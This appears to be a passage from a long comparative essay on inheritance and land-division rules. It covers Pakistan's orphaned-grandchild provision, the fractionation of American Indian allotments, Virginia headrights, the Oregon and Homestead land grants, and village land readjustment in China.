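In Shah Zaman's case, the lower appellate court had added a second step. It treated Mir Afzal's 2/3 as his own estate and divided it under the classical rules, half to his daughter, Zarina Jan, and half to his sister, Akbar Jan. This left Zarina Jan with 1/3 of Shah Zaman's estate and Akbar Jan with 2/3. The Peshawar High Court reversed this, reasoning that the Ordinance had adopted division per stirpes to keep the dead son's share intact. In a similar case, the dead son's relatives claimed half of what his daughter was to receive. The judge wrote that if the law had meant her to get less than the whole share, "nothing was easier for the law-maker than to have said so".

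The Lahore High Court disagreed in 1983. Sufaid Khan's only son had died before him, leaving one daughter, Zainab. Sufaid Khan's nephew, Kamal Khan, also claimed the estate. The lower courts had given Zainab all of it. The High Court gave her half, reasoning that she should not receive more than she would have if her father had outlived her grandfather and then died. Pakistan's Supreme Court adopted this reading in 1990, holding that the legislature had not meant to override the Islamic shares. NSK Law Firm's *Muslim Family Laws Ordinance (VIII of 1961)* (2020) summarises a later judgment that also reduced an only daughter's award from all of her dead father's share to half of it.

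Huq also discusses a 1990 Supreme Court case about a woman who left a son and the daughter of a dead daughter. The dead daughter would have inherited 1/3 of the estate had she lived. On the Peshawar reading the granddaughter takes all of that third, while on the Lahore reading she takes 1/6 of the estate and the rest of the third goes to her mother's other heirs, including the son.

The legal scholar Lucy Carroll, whose criticism both Huq and Mohmand report, argues that the courts rewrote the section, since its text contains no second step. She finds it unsurprising that a law meant to help orphaned grandchildren would give them more than traditional law did. Zainab's case supports her, because classical law already gave a dead son's only daughter half the estate when the other claimant was a nephew, so on the Supreme Court's reading the reform gave Zainab nothing extra.

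Huq defends the Supreme Court by comparing section 4 to insurance, which should cover a loss and no more. On the Peshawar reading, Zarina Jan gets 2/3 if her father dies just before her grandfather but only 1/3 if he dies just after. Huq wonders whether a daughter might then wish her parents to die first. This is far-fetched as a prediction, and classical law creates a similar temptation for the aunt, whose share rises from 1/3 to as much as 3/4 if her brother dies first. Huq makes a better argument about fairness, that a law can give orphans what they would have inherited had their parent outlived the grandparent, without taking anything from the parent's other heirs, such as the widow.

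The Supreme Court's reading also makes a branch's total share depend on who is in it. Section 4 as worded gives Mir Afzal's children 2/3 of the estate between them, however many there are. The second step gives part of that to his sister if he left only daughters. One daughter then keeps 1/3 of the whole estate, and two or more share 4/9. If he left a son, his children keep the full 2/3.

In a case about the Fikree family, the Sindh High Court adopted another reading, applying section 4 only to grandchildren who would otherwise receive nothing. The dead man had left six daughters and the son and daughter of a dead son. Classical law limited the daughters to 2/3 and left the grandchildren 1/3. Under section 4, the grandchildren would have taken their father's share, which was two parts of eight, or 1/4. When the only heirs are daughters and a dead son's children, including at least one grandson,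 section 4 gives those children less than classical law does if there are more than four daughters. The court's reading avoids that loss but adds a condition that is not in the statute. According to Mohmand, no other court has followed it.

### Widows and great-grandchildren

If a dead son's notional share passes to his heirs as though he had died just after his father, his widow should receive part of it. Mohmand found that the courts have repeatedly refused her a share, reasoning that the section mentions only children. Yet they let the dead son's male relatives share, and in one case the Lahore High Court let a dead daughter's widower share too. Mohmand objects that judges read the text literally against widows, who often need the same protection as the orphans, but not against male relatives. Huq's best example therefore counts against the courts' practice, because the widow he wants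 to protect still gets nothing.

The Supreme Court considered the wording again in 2022. A woman had died in 2015 owning a house in Islamabad, and her great-grandchildren claimed a share through her son, who had died in 1992, and his son, who had died in 2005. Malik (2022), in *Top court explains family laws Section 4*, reports that the court dismissed the claim because the section covers only grandchildren who are alive when the owner dies. Strict per stirpes division would have given the great-grandchildren the share, and Egypt's bequest can also reach great-grandchildren.

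Justice Munib Akhtar, who wrote the judgment, also pointed out that the section refers to the dead person's "children", not their "legal heirs", and concluded that it excludes spouses. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the 1990 reading, which lets other relatives inherit as the dead child's heirs.

### Fights over the family record

Since section 4 makes a grandchild's claim depend on descent, relatives who want to defeat the claim can challenge the proof of descent. Mohmand cites two cases in which the court refused supposed grandchildren a share because the documentary evidence did not satisfy it. He expects more litigants to tamper with evidence to defeat the claims of genuine grandchildren, now that the courts have closed off other defences.

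Omitting an heir from the land records can keep her family from inheriting for decades. Aslam (2026), in *Federal Constitutional Court gives landmark verdict in inheritance case*, describes a land dispute in Wazirabad in which the revenue records omitted a landowner's dead daughter, Sardar Begum, and her heirs got nothing. Other heirs eventually acknowledged that she was the landowner's daughter. The court awarded her share to her heirs and ordered officials to review the finished division of the land. Aslam does not mention section 4.

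Relatives also argue about dates, because the section applies only if the grandparent died after the Ordinance came into force. The parent may have died earlier. One court stretched this limit by holding that succession to certain property opened only in 1996, when the grandfather's right to it matured, although he had died in 1960.

### The ruling of 2000 and the appeal

Religious opponents challenged section 4 long before 2000. The Shariat Bench of the Peshawar High Court ruled that it was contrary to Islam, but the Supreme Court's Shariat bench reversed that ruling because the High Court lacked jurisdiction. The Supreme Court's bench later allowed wider review of such laws, and the Federal Shariat Court, which tests legislation against Islamic principles, heard a new challenge. Dawn's *SC adjourns family laws petition hearing* reports 37 petitions against section 4 and other parts of the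 Ordinance.

On 5 January 2000 the court ruled that the Qur'an covers the matter unambiguously and that section 4 conflicts with its rules of inheritance. The section was to lapse at the end of March, and the court left parliament to find another way to help the grandchildren.

Section 4 did not lapse, because an appeal to the Shariat Appellate Bench of the Supreme Court automatically suspends such a ruling. Lawyers have still cited the ruling against grandchildren, and at least one district judge relied on it, though the High Court set his decision aside. According to The News' *24 years on*, most of the original parties and their advocates might have died waiting. Bibi (2025) reported that the appeal was still pending and the section still in force. The bench does hear appeals, and in March 2026 it dismissed one about the law of pre-emption (The News, *Shariat Appellate Bench dismisses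 appeal against Federal Shariat Court’s 2019 verdict*, 2026). The section 4 appeal still appears to be undecided, nearly 27 years after the ruling.

Bibi notes that in 1980 and again in 2006, Pakistan's Council of Islamic Ideology, which advises the government on Islamic law, proposed an obligatory bequest instead. Under Egypt's version, Zarina Jan would again receive her classical share, and the two grandsons with a living uncle would share a third of the estate rather than half.

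## American Indian allotments and land divided among heirs

When heirs keep inherited land in common, each heir's death divides that heir's share again, and after a few generations hundreds of people may own the same field. This process, called *fractionation*, has gone furthest on American Indian reservations. In the late nineteenth century, the federal government began dividing land that tribes held in common into parcels, called allotments, and assigning them to tribal members.

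### Family parcels, then equal parcels

The main statute was the General Allotment Act of 1887, titled *An act to provide for the allotment of lands in severalty* (that is, in separate ownership). It let the President order a reservation divided and set each person's acreage by their position in a family. In 1891 the U.S. Congress replaced this scale with a flat 80 acres each, in *An act to amend and further extend the benefits of the act*.

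| Person | Acres under the 1887 Act | Acres under the 1891 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Head of a family | 160 | 80 |
| Wife of a family head | none | 80 |
| Single person over 18 | 80 | 80 |
| Orphan under 18 | 80 | 80 |
| Other single person under 18 | 40 | 80 |

The 1887 scale was a compromise between dividing by household and dividing by head. A married couple got 160 acres, all in the husband's name if he was the head, plus 40 for each child. A couple with four children got 320 acres, which the amendment raised to 480. A childless couple got 160 under either law. A widowed parent with one child got 200 acres under the 1887 scale but only 160 under the amendment.

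The amendment gives no reason for the change, but the table shows that wives gained, as did children living with their parents. An obvious defect of the old scale was that a wife whose husband deserted her had no allotment of her own. Congress also told officials to equalise existing allotments where a reservation had enough land for 80 acres per member. They could do this only by adding land, because the amendment forbade reducing any allotment the Secretary of the Interior had approved.

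A family had little chance to gain land by growing. Under the 1887 Act, a child could receive an allotment only if born before the date of the President's order for that reservation. Children born later would normally have to inherit land. For the Sac and Fox of the Missouri, the 1891 amendment set a retroactive cut-off. Anyone not on the tribe's roll on 1 January 1890, nearly fourteen months before the amendment became law, could receive neither an allotment nor the tribe's annuity payments, unless a claim to membership was already pending.

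### What allotment was for

Allotment was not a generous policy, even though the parcels were equal. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hodel v. Irving* (1987) attributes it partly to a wish to make Indians give up their nomadic ways and assimilate, and partly to pressure to open more land to white settlers. The 1887 Act served both aims. Once each member had a parcel, or sooner if the President thought it best for the tribe, the government could negotiate to buy the rest of the reservation. If it bought farmland, it had to reserve that land for settlers, in tracts of up to 160 acres.

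Tribes lost about 90 million acres through allotment, mostly to non-Indians in forced sales, according to the Bureau of Indian Affairs director's testimony to Congress, *Examining the Opportunities and Challenges of Land Consolidation in Indian Country* (LaCounte, 2024). The allotments that Indians kept were often poor land. The Meriam Report, a 1928 survey, found many families on land where a trained white farmer could scarcely have made a living.

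The United States held each parcel in trust for 25 years, a period the President could extend, to stop allottees from selling too soon. Any sale during that time was void. When an allottee died, the land went to the heirs under the law of the surrounding state or territory. Congress ended new allotments in 1934, but existing ones stayed in trust and continued to pass to heirs.

### One allotment over four generations

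Suppose a widow with an 80-acre allotment dies without a will and leaves four children. Each child receives an *undivided* quarter, a share in the whole tract rather than a particular 20 acres. If every later owner also leaves four heirs and the land rents for $1,000 a year, the shares shrink as follows.

| Generation after the allottee | Owners | Interest of each | Equivalent acres | Yearly rent of each |
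|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 1/4 | 20 | $250 |
| Second | 16 | 1/16 | 5 | $62.50 |
| Third | 64 | 1/64 | 1.25 | $15.63 |
| Fourth | 256 | 1/256 | 0.31 | $3.91 |

If each owner leaves *h* heirs, the tract has *h*ᵍ owners after *g* generations, each holding 1/*h*ᵍ of it. In real families the number of heirs varies, so division by branch leaves cousins with unequal interests.

Fractionation happens even when the population doesn't grow, because every tract is divided among all the heirs. Suppose everyone in the first generation had 80 acres and every couple since then has had exactly two children. Each child inherits half of the mother's land and half of the father's. After four generations, each person owns 1/16 of sixteen different tracts (assuming that no relatives have married each other). That still adds up to 80 acres, but nobody can farm any of it without the agreement of the tract's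 fifteen other owners. With four children per couple, each person would still own shares in sixteen tracts, but each share would be only 1/256, or five acres in all.

By the 1980s, the average tract on the Lake Traverse Reservation of the Sisseton-Wahpeton Sioux in the Dakotas had 196 owners, and the average owner held interests in 14 tracts.

### Tract 1305

The Supreme Court illustrated the problem with Tract 1305, a 40-acre parcel at Lake Traverse that had 439 owners and brought in $1,080 a year. Two-thirds of the owners received less than a dollar a year, and a third received less than five cents. The largest holder received $82.85 a year, and the smallest was due one cent every 177 years. If all 439 had agreed to sell the tract for its estimated value of $8,000, the smallest holder would have received $0.000418. The Bureau of Indian Affairs estimated that administering the tract cost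 $17,560 a year, about sixteen times the income and more than twice the land's estimated value.

The smallest interest is roughly one part in 19 million, or about thirteen square inches of the 40 acres. Dividing among four heirs at a time would take about twelve rounds to reach that fraction, and the tract had been in private hands for far fewer than twelve generations. Some estates must have had many more than four heirs. Shares can also split more than once within a generation, since an owner who dies childless may leave an interest to brothers, sisters, nephews and nieces.

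The tract has since fragmented further. The Department of the Interior's *Ten Years of Restoring Land and Building Trust* (2023) reports 1,192 owners besides the tribe. The tract's income had risen to $6,422 a year, but the smallest interest would now take 1,073 years to earn its owner one cent.

### Returning small interests to the tribe

Officials had known about fractionation since at least 1928, and by 1960 about half of the 12 million acres of allotted trust land had more than one owner. In 1983, Congress passed the Indian Land Consolidation Act. Under section 207, if an owner died holding 2% or less of a tract, and that interest had earned under $100 in the previous year, it went to the tribe even if the owner had made a will. The heirs received no compensation.

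The law took effect the day the President signed it. Seven weeks later, the Bureau of Indian Affairs told its offices how owners could avoid it. Owners could buy enough from their co-owners to rise above 2%, give their interest to relatives or co-owners while keeping the use of it for life, or have the tract partitioned so that they held a larger fraction of a smaller piece. Buying from co-owners would have helped consolidate the land. Owners had little time to try any of these options, and the first deaths that led to *Hodel v. Irving* occurred that same month.

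Four members of the Oglala Sioux Tribe died between March and June 1983, owning 41 small interests in land between them. One woman owned 26 of these, worth about $2,700, and left all her property to her five children. The Supreme Court agreed that fractionation was a serious problem and that the tribe's members would gain from consolidation. But it held that Congress had taken property without compensation, because section 207 abolished almost entirely the right to pass on this kind of property. The section applied even when the heir already owned part of the same tract and inheritance would have reduced the number of owners.

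Justice Stevens agreed with the result but objected that this last argument relied on the rights of hypothetical owners, since none of the inheritances in the case would have consolidated ownership of any land. He thought the law was at fault because it gave the actual owners no reasonable time to rearrange their affairs.

Congress had already amended the section in 1984, while the first case was on appeal. Owners could now leave a small interest by will, but only to someone who already owned part of the same tract. William Youpee, a member of the Sioux and Assiniboine Tribes of the Fort Peck Reservation in Montana, died in 1990 with interests together worth $1,239. His will left each one to a single descendant, so the number of owners would not have increased. Eight U.S. Supreme Court justices struck down the amended section too in *Babbitt v. Youpee* (1997). They found that the group of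 permitted heirs was so small that it would seldom include the owner's own children. Justice Stevens dissented because Youpee had had more than six years to sell the interests or give them away.

### One heir for small interests

In 1987 the Court had suggested that a milder rule might be acceptable. Congress could stop small interests from passing to heirs automatically, so an owner who wanted to keep one in the family would have to name an heir in a will.

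The American Indian Probate Reform Act of 2004 is gentler still. When someone dies without a will and owns less than 5% of a tract, the whole interest goes to the oldest eligible child, or if there are no children, to the oldest grandchild, and then to the oldest great-grandchild. The tribe inherits only if there are none of these. A surviving spouse who lives on the land can stay there for life. Larger interests are still divided among several heirs, and owners can avoid the single-heir rule by making a will.

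In the example of four heirs per owner, each person in the second generation holds 1/16, or 6.25%. This is above the limit, so those interests divide once more, to 1/64. From then on each interest passes to a single person, and the tract has 64 owners in the fourth generation instead of 256. But the younger children inherit nothing from that tract, much as they did when English land went to the heir at law.

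The single-heir rule cannot undo fractionation that has already happened, and it covers only deaths from June 2006 onwards. Tract 1305 gained nearly 700 owners between 2003 and 2022. Some of them may have inherited from people who died before the rule took effect, since federal probate takes more than two years on average, but the rule did not stop the tract's ownership from growing.

### Buying the interests back

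The largest remedy was the Land Buy-Back Program, which the Department of the Interior ran from 2012 to November 2022. It came out of a 1996 lawsuit in which Elouise Cobell and four others sued the government for mismanaging the income it collected on Indian trust land. The case settled in 2009 for $3.4 billion, of which $1.9 billion was for buying fractional interests from owners willing to sell and placing them in trust for the tribe.

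The federal Land Buy-Back Program offered $4.3 billion to 163,763 owners at 53 locations and paid $1.69 billion to about 123,000 people. The government acquired about 1.07 million interests, equivalent to nearly 3 million acres. Tribes gained or increased a stake in almost 52,000 tracts but reached full ownership of only 1,916. Partial ownership was still useful. The Navajo Nation had been unable to pave a road because it could not find the roughly 400 landowners whose approval it needed, and after the purchases it no longer had to find them.

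Before the programme there were more than 2.9 million purchasable interests. Subtracting the purchases should leave about 1.8 million, but the department counted 2.4 million at the end. The difference comes partly from new heirs and partly from older interests being recorded for the first time. At the Cherokee reservation in Oklahoma, for example, recorded interests rose 283% from 2014, largely because the Bureau of Indian Affairs began entering existing interests that its title system had left out.

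The Bureau of Indian Affairs' *What is Fractionation?* still lists nearly 2.4 million interests in more than 100,000 tracts. The Interior Department had about 2.77 million on record at the end of 2022, by a wider count.

LaCounte told Congress that without further effort the number of interests would pass its old level in about 14 years, which implies a net increase of some 35,000 a year. The programme paid an average of just under $1,600 per interest, so holding the number steady at that price would cost more than $50 million a year. The Bureau of Indian Affairs (2026) lists $4 million for land consolidation in 2025 and the same in 2026, enough for about 2,500 interests a year. In 2009 a senior official estimated that solving the problem would cost $6–8 billion.

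### Heirs or the trust?

Outside reservations, state inheritance laws also make heirs co-owners. But an owner there can usually sell a share to a sibling or ask a court to partition the land, and a family that neglects a worthless interest may lose it for unpaid property tax. All of these reduce the number of owners, though sometimes by forcing the family off the land.

In *Babbitt v. Youpee* the Supreme Court identified three causes of fractionation on allotted land. Many Indians died without wills, so their interests went to several heirs. Federal restrictions made it hard for the owners of small interests to transfer them. Because states could not tax the land, keeping a tiny interest cost its owner nothing. Only the first cause concerns division among heirs, and Congress contributed to it by imposing state inheritance law on the allotments and not letting allottees make wills until 1910.

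These causes acted on the same land together, so nobody can say how many of today's interests each one produced. They did different kinds of damage, though. Division among heirs creates new interests at each death, while the trust restrictions and the tax exemption keep the old ones from merging again. The high cost of administration comes mostly from the trust, because the government must keep accounts and run a probate however little the property is worth. In 2004 an official put the average cost of a probate at more than $3,000.

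Land sits idle because of both the consent rules and the number of owners. Federal rules require the owners of more than half of a tract to approve a farm lease. Leases for homes and businesses need approval from the owners of 90% of the tract if it has two to five owners, and 80% if it has six to ten. A few siblings who know each other can manage this, but it is much harder when hundreds of owners have scattered and some have died with their estates unsettled. About 64% of fractionated tracts earned their individual owners nothing in the 2022 fiscal year.

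Lifting the restrictions would have let owners combine their interests, but it would also have let the land pass out of Indian ownership. Something close to this happened in eastern Oklahoma, where the Cherokee and four other tribes took allotments under separate agreements. For decades, the restrictions on selling an allotment there depended on the owner's degree of Indian ancestry, and they ended when the land passed to an heir with too little Indian ancestry. The Department of the Interior reports that little more than 2% of the about 16 million acres allotted to members of the five tribes is still restricted.

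## Land grants by head and by family in colonial and frontier America

In 1887 Congress gave each family head on a divided reservation 160 acres, the same amount it had been offering settlers since the Homestead Act of 1862. By then, governments in North America had been giving land to settlers for more than two centuries and had counted families in different ways. Virginia granted land for every person whose passage someone had paid, including children. In Oregon a husband and wife each got land, but their young children got none. Under the Homestead Act, a family got one claim regardless of its size.

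The table shows the acres each household could obtain. The Virginia figures assume that the family paid for its own voyage, and the Homestead figures are maximums.

| Household | Virginia, from 1618 | Oregon, residents by 1 December 1850 | Oregon, later arrivals | Homestead Act, from 1862 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single man | 50 | 320 | 160 | 160 |
| Couple without children | 100 | 640 | 320 | 160 |
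| Couple with six young children | 400 | 640 | 320 | 160 |
| Couple with four young children and two unmarried sons over 21 | 400 | 1,280 | 640 | 480 |

A couple with six young children got eight times as much land as a single man in Virginia, twice as much in Oregon, and the same amount under the Homestead Act.

All of this land was taken from its Native inhabitants. Virginia Places' *How Colonists Acquired Title to Land in Virginia* explains that English monarchs claimed it by rights of discovery and conquest, and on that basis gave it to colonists without compensating the people who lived there. Colonists occasionally paid those people to lower the risk of attack. The United States usually obtained a treaty before granting land, often under threat or after a war.

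### Virginia's headright

The Virginia Company, which ran the colony until 1624, needed settlers and had little money to ship them. In 1618 it promised 50 acres for each person who settled in Virginia, a right that became known as a *headright*. According to the Library of Virginia's *Headrights*, the land went to whoever had paid for the settler's voyage. Passengers were supposed to stay for three years, but the payer could still claim land for one who died after boarding.

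About three-quarters of the colony's seventeenth-century immigrants were indentured servants, bound to work for several years in return for their passage. A planter who imported ten of them could claim 500 acres, while the servants received land only if their contracts promised it. Planters also claimed land for enslaved Africans, occasionally by the middle of the century and often by the 1690s. The rule therefore granted land according to the number of people transported, but gave it to those who could afford to transport them.

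Philip Bruce's economic history of the colony, which Dinsmore Documentation republishes, says the rule was wise at first because it kept private landownership from far outpacing the population. Passage cost about £6, and equipping a servant roughly doubled that. Genfiles' *Headrights*, a guide for genealogists, notes that the total was far more than 50 acres of uncleared land was worth. Planters recovered the money from the tobacco their servants grew, and hardly anyone would have shipped a labourer across the Atlantic for the land alone. But a claimant who could avoid paying for the voyage stood to gain from every extra name.

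### One passenger, several claims

To claim land, an importer went before a county court, or the governor and his council, and swore to a list of the people he had brought over. The clerk gave him a certificate. The colonial secretary's office, which kept the land records, was supposed to check the list before authorising a survey. The governor then signed a *patent*, which conferred title. The importer could sell the certificate, so the person who received the land might never have met anyone on the list.

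Some claimants counted the same traveller more than once. John Chew's 1637 patent for 700 acres included 100 acres for his own arrivals in 1622 and 1623. Sarah Law received 300 acres for importing John Good, probably a sailor, six times. In 1651 another patentee collected eight headrights for his own eight crossings. Bruce thinks this last grant followed the letter of the law but violated its spirit. Courts seem to have accepted claims for repeat arrivals from the beginning.

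Different people could also claim land for the same passenger. The ship's master might claim 50 acres for carrying a servant, the merchant who bought the servant's contract another 50, and the planter who bought it from the merchant 50 more. If two planters bought the contract together, each might claim, so one immigrant could yield 200 acres. Some masters swore that they had imported passengers who had paid their own fares, and also their own crews, who then left on the next voyage. The sailors might then swear that they had imported themselves. To avoid being caught, a master could go to a different county court the following year.

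Eventually people claimed headrights without bringing anyone over. They copied names from old record books or made them up, and one man added a zero to his patent to turn 40 headrights into 400. By the early 1690s, clerks in the secretary's office were selling headrights for one to five shillings each. A real immigrant's passage cost £6, or 120 shillings, so a headright bought from a clerk cost at most one twenty-fourth as much.

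Bruce explains that Virginians put up with this because, once the colony had enough workers, a planter who wanted the empty tract next door as pasture did not want to import more servants to get it, and a poor man could not afford to. Buying a headright from a clerk was in effect buying public land. From 1699 the colony sold land openly at five shillings for 50 acres, and in 1705 its assembly wrote that price into law. The governor and council also limited headrights to British subjects in 1699, which ended claims for enslaved people.

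### How common was the fraud?

Much of the testimony dates from the 1690s, when the Board of Trade in London was gathering evidence for a reform of the land system. Francis Nicholson, who had governed Virginia from 1690 to 1692, said he had heard that clerks commonly sold headrights. Edward Randolph, a customs official, had "heard of many false certificates". Both men were well placed to know but were reporting hearsay. Bruce relies largely on one book of 1697 for the tricks of shipmasters and sailors. He adds that many seamen owned land in Virginia, although they could have bought it honestly. A document of 1668, in which Thomas Sheppard of Plymouth, England, put an agent in charge of 150 headrights, is better evidence. Bruce suspects that most of the immigrants listed, or their masters, had already claimed the same land.

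Comparing headrights with immigrants does not show how common fraud was. Patents issued between 1635 and 1700 list about 82,000 headrights, enough for 4.1 million acres. One estimate puts immigration over the century at more than 100,000, but it is based largely on the headright lists, so it cannot be used to check them. Even an independent estimate would not rule out fraud, because many real immigrants never appeared in a patent.

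Genfiles reports a more direct test, which compares certificates from the Surry and Lower Norfolk county courts with the names in later patents. It found only a few people whom claimants had counted twice within the same county. This is the best evidence that duplication was less common than the famous cases suggest. However, the test would miss a shipmaster who claimed the same people in different counties, and a clerk who sold a made-up name did not need a county certificate.

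The same research, together with an unpublished study of a third county, found that more than half of all certificates never led to a patent. Certificates that covered many people were more likely to be used, so the share of individual headrights that went unused was lower, perhaps 40%. Land was plentiful and labour was scarce, so many holders of genuine rights had no use for them. That would help explain why the clerks charged only a shilling for each right. At that price, perjury cannot have been very profitable unless someone claimed many false rights.

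The abuse probably weakened the link between land and settlement more than it enriched any single cheat. Randolph reported in 1696 that owners had improved less than 1% of the roughly 5 million acres under patent. The Library of Virginia blames fraud and the trade in headrights for the large tracts that merchants, shippers and speculators accumulated. But an honest trade in certificates would also have concentrated land, since anyone with enough money could buy other people's rights. Many large estates later broke up through sales and inheritance, and small farmers made up most of Virginia's landowners in the early 1700s.

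### Oregon's bonus for a wife

Britain and the United States both claimed the Oregon Country until they divided it by treaty in 1846. American settlers there formed a provisional government in 1843 and promised themselves claims of 640 acres, partly to attract more Americans. Congress was slow to recognise these claims, though it felt an obligation to people who had risked the journey. It passed *The Donation Land Claim Act* in 1850, after the dispute with Britain was over. The grants rewarded settlers who had helped to strengthen the American claim, and drew others onto land that Native peoples still held.

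A single man already living in Oregon could receive 320 acres, and a married man 640. Half of the married man's grant went to his wife, "to be held in her own right", as the US Supreme Court later quoted the clause, at a time when husbands still controlled much of their wives' property. Men who came after 1 December 1850 received half these amounts. Everyone had to live on the land and cultivate it for four years, which Congress shortened to one year in 1854.

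Congress made it harder than Virginia had to collect other people's claims. Later arrivals had to swear that they wanted the land for themselves and had not agreed to pass it on. Any contract to sell a claim was void if the settler made it before receiving the patent, and two disinterested witnesses had to confirm that the settler had lived there. Nobody could receive more than one grant. Marriage was therefore the simplest way for a man to enlarge his family's holding.

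The Act gave bachelors already in Oregon until 1 December 1851 to marry and qualify for the larger grant. It set no minimum age for a wife, and the territory had far fewer women than men. Settlers' recollections and local histories describe a rush of weddings, some with girls of 14 or younger, and attribute it to the land grants.

This evidence makes it likely that the Act hastened some marriages, but it gives little indication of how many. People were most likely to remember the most startling weddings, often decades later. Girls also married young on frontiers where their husbands received no extra land, and the shortage of women would have led to early proposals even without the Act. Counting weddings before and after the deadline would be a better test, especially if it also compared the brides' ages with those of brides before 1850. A sharp peak in late 1851 would be hard to explain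 without the bonus, although it might only mean that engaged couples married sooner than planned.

Court cases show how much land could depend on having a wife. David Maynard, who had left his wife in Ohio, claimed 640 acres as a married man in April 1852. That December the territorial legislature dissolved the marriage, and the courts eventually held that his former wife had no right to any of the land. Another lawsuit alleged that a settler named Sexton had obtained 640 acres by passing off a woman he had married unlawfully as his lawful wife.

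The Act limited its grants to white settlers and what it called "American half-breed Indians". It excluded Black people and Hawaiians, according to Oregon Encyclopedia's *Oregon Donation Land Act*. Samuel Thurston, Oregon's delegate to Congress, called ending Native title the "first prerequisite step". Before passing the Act, Congress authorised commissioners to negotiate treaties and remove the tribes. Malaria had already devastated the Kalapuya bands of the Willamette Valley. In the Rogue Valley, where Native people resisted the settlers and miners, white volunteers drove them off their hunting and gathering grounds in 1852 and 1853. The army later moved most of the survivors to a reservation on the coast.

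By the time the Act expired in 1855, about 7,000 settlers had claimed 2.5 million acres, an average of about 357 acres each. Oregon's population grew from 11,873 in 1850 to around 60,000 in 1860. The land must have attracted some of the newcomers, though migration had begun before the Act and others came for gold.

### One homestead for a family

The Homestead Act dropped the bonus for a wife. It offered one claim of up to 160 acres to anyone who headed a family or was at least 21, and who was a citizen or had declared an intention to become one. It excluded people who had fought against the United States but allowed unmarried women and widows to apply. The Act did not mention race, but its citizenship test shut out Asian immigrants, whom the law barred from naturalising, and most Native people. Black Americans had no secure claim to citizenship until 1866.

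Supporters of the Act wanted the public land to become farms that families owned and worked themselves, and they feared that planters and speculators would otherwise take it. In the wetter parts of the Midwest, 160 acres was about as much as one family could farm. Since the aim was one farm for each family, the size of the grant didn't depend on the number of children. A family of ten had 16 acres per person while a bachelor had 160, but the family also had more people to work the land, and each child could file a separate claim on turning 21.

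That last provision let families build larger farms. A father, his two sons and his daughter could each claim a quarter of the same square mile if the children were grown and unmarried. Together they could hold 640 acres and share their horses and machinery. Each was supposed to live on their own claim for five years, so relatives sometimes built their cabins close to the corner where the claims met. Once they had title, the children could sell or rent their land to their father.

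The children were entitled to their claims as adults, and many surely meant to farm for themselves. But every applicant had to swear that the land was for his or her own use, and if the father had planned from the start to run all four quarters as one farm, the separate claims were a case of splitting. The two cases are hard to tell apart in land records. Adjoining claims under one surname suggest that the claimants were related, but they don't show who ran the farm or what the family had agreed beforehand.

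The incentive to combine claims was strongest on the dry western plains, where 160 acres often could not support a family. A settler there could also enlarge a farm without relatives' claims, for example by taking another 160 acres under the Timber Culture Act of 1873 in return for planting trees. Congress raised the limit to 320 acres in some dry areas in 1909 and to 640 acres of grazing land in 1916.

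The Homestead Act also changed the best time for a woman to marry if she wanted land. In Oregon in 1851, she could get land under the Donation Act only by marrying. Under the Homestead Act, a wife living with her husband normally could not file her own claim, so an engaged woman did better to file before the wedding.

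## Chinese village land shared by headcount or fixed by household

American land grants were final, so a family got no more land for a child born after it received title. In China, many villages divided their farmland among households in the early 1980s, then divided it again a few years later because some families had grown and others had shrunk. The central government has discouraged redividing land since 1993 and now largely forbids it. Each household is supposed to keep the same land whether it grows or shrinks.

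### Dividing the collective's land

Before the reforms, villagers farmed in production teams and shared the harvest. Family farming returned between 1980 and 1983, and Unger, in *Abandoning Collective Farming and the Effects on Labour*, dates the largest number of conversions to 1981. The village collective still owned the land. Households could not sell it but held contracts to farm it. According to Lan (2026), in *Long-Term Certainty for Farming Families*, these contracts ran for 15 years at first and for another 30 from the late 1990s.

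Each village had to decide whom to count. Liu (2000), in *China's Land System and Population Birth*, describes three methods. A village could divide all its land equally among its inhabitants, babies included. It could divide part of the land that way, as "grain ration land", and the rest among people of working age. Or it could divide all the land among people of working age, so a child brought the family no land until reaching that age. Of the 80 villages surveyed, all those in Henan province used the first method, while about 27% of those in Zhejiang, a richer coastal province, used the third. Liu found that villages with higher incomes or better land generally chose less equal divisions.

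Births, deaths and marriages soon made a village's division of land uneven. In a full readjustment, the village took back all the land and gave every household new plots. In a partial one, a household that had shrunk gave up a plot to one that had grown, and the others kept what they had. Half of the Henan villages in Liu's survey redistributed land when families changed in size, but only a tenth of those in Zhejiang did.

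Villages readjusted land on orders from higher officials as well as in response to population change. Kung and Shimokawa (2012), in *Land Reallocations, Passive Land Rental, and the Development of Rental Markets*, used a 2003 survey of 95 villages in six provinces. Of 54 villages, 31 had carried out a full readjustment because higher officials told them to when contracts came up for renewal in the late 1990s. Only 12 had done so mainly because their families had changed.

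### What a birth was worth

Suppose a village has 300 mu of land (a mu is a fifteenth of a hectare) and 50 households of four people each. Each person's share is 1.5 mu, so each household has 6 mu. If one couple has another child and the village redivides the land equally per person, that family's holding rises to 300 × 5/201, or 7.46 mu. The other 49 households lose 0.03 mu each, about 20 square metres.

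Critics thought this arrangement encouraged large families, because the whole village bore part of the cost of each child. Liu traces the problem to the production teams, which gave out grain partly by headcount. In *试论抑制农村人口过速增长的土地制度建设*, an article on using land policy to slow population growth, Yang writes that the teams distributed 60% or 70% of the harvest by head and gave the rest to workers for their labour. A newborn brought the family a basic ration straight away.

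A family had to feed a new child without extra land until the next readjustment, and the land, once received, was useful only if someone had time to farm it. If all 50 households had a fifth member, each would have 6 mu again.

The second criticism concerned the soil. Manure improves a plot for years, so a farmer who may soon lose the plot has less reason to spread it. Kung and Shimokawa cite several studies that support this, but the evidence is mixed. In *土地调整、地权稳定性与农民长期投资激励*, Xu and Zhang used a 2001 farm survey to separate investments tied to a particular plot from those a farmer could use elsewhere. Where villages took land from shrinking households, investments usable elsewhere fell sharply. Giving land to growing households had no such effect, and neither practice changed how much manure farmers used. This fits poorly with the simple theory, which predicts that manure use would fall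 first.

Defenders of readjustment saw it as insurance. A growing family could not buy farmland, and few villagers could rely on a pension or unemployment pay. Yao (1999), in *中国农地制度*, a paper on China's farmland system, argues that judgments of the system's economic performance should count this security as well as output, partly because security affects how well people use their resources. Gains and losses of land would also partly cancel out over a lifetime, since a couple would gain land while their children were small and give some back when their parents died or their daughters married and left.

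The fairness argument for readjustment rests on collective ownership. If the land belongs to all the villagers together, it is hard to explain why someone born the year after a division should have none. Kung and Shimokawa write that village membership, usually gained by birth or marriage, guaranteed a person the use of land. On this view, readjustment gave new members land they were already entitled to use.

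### The Meitan experiment

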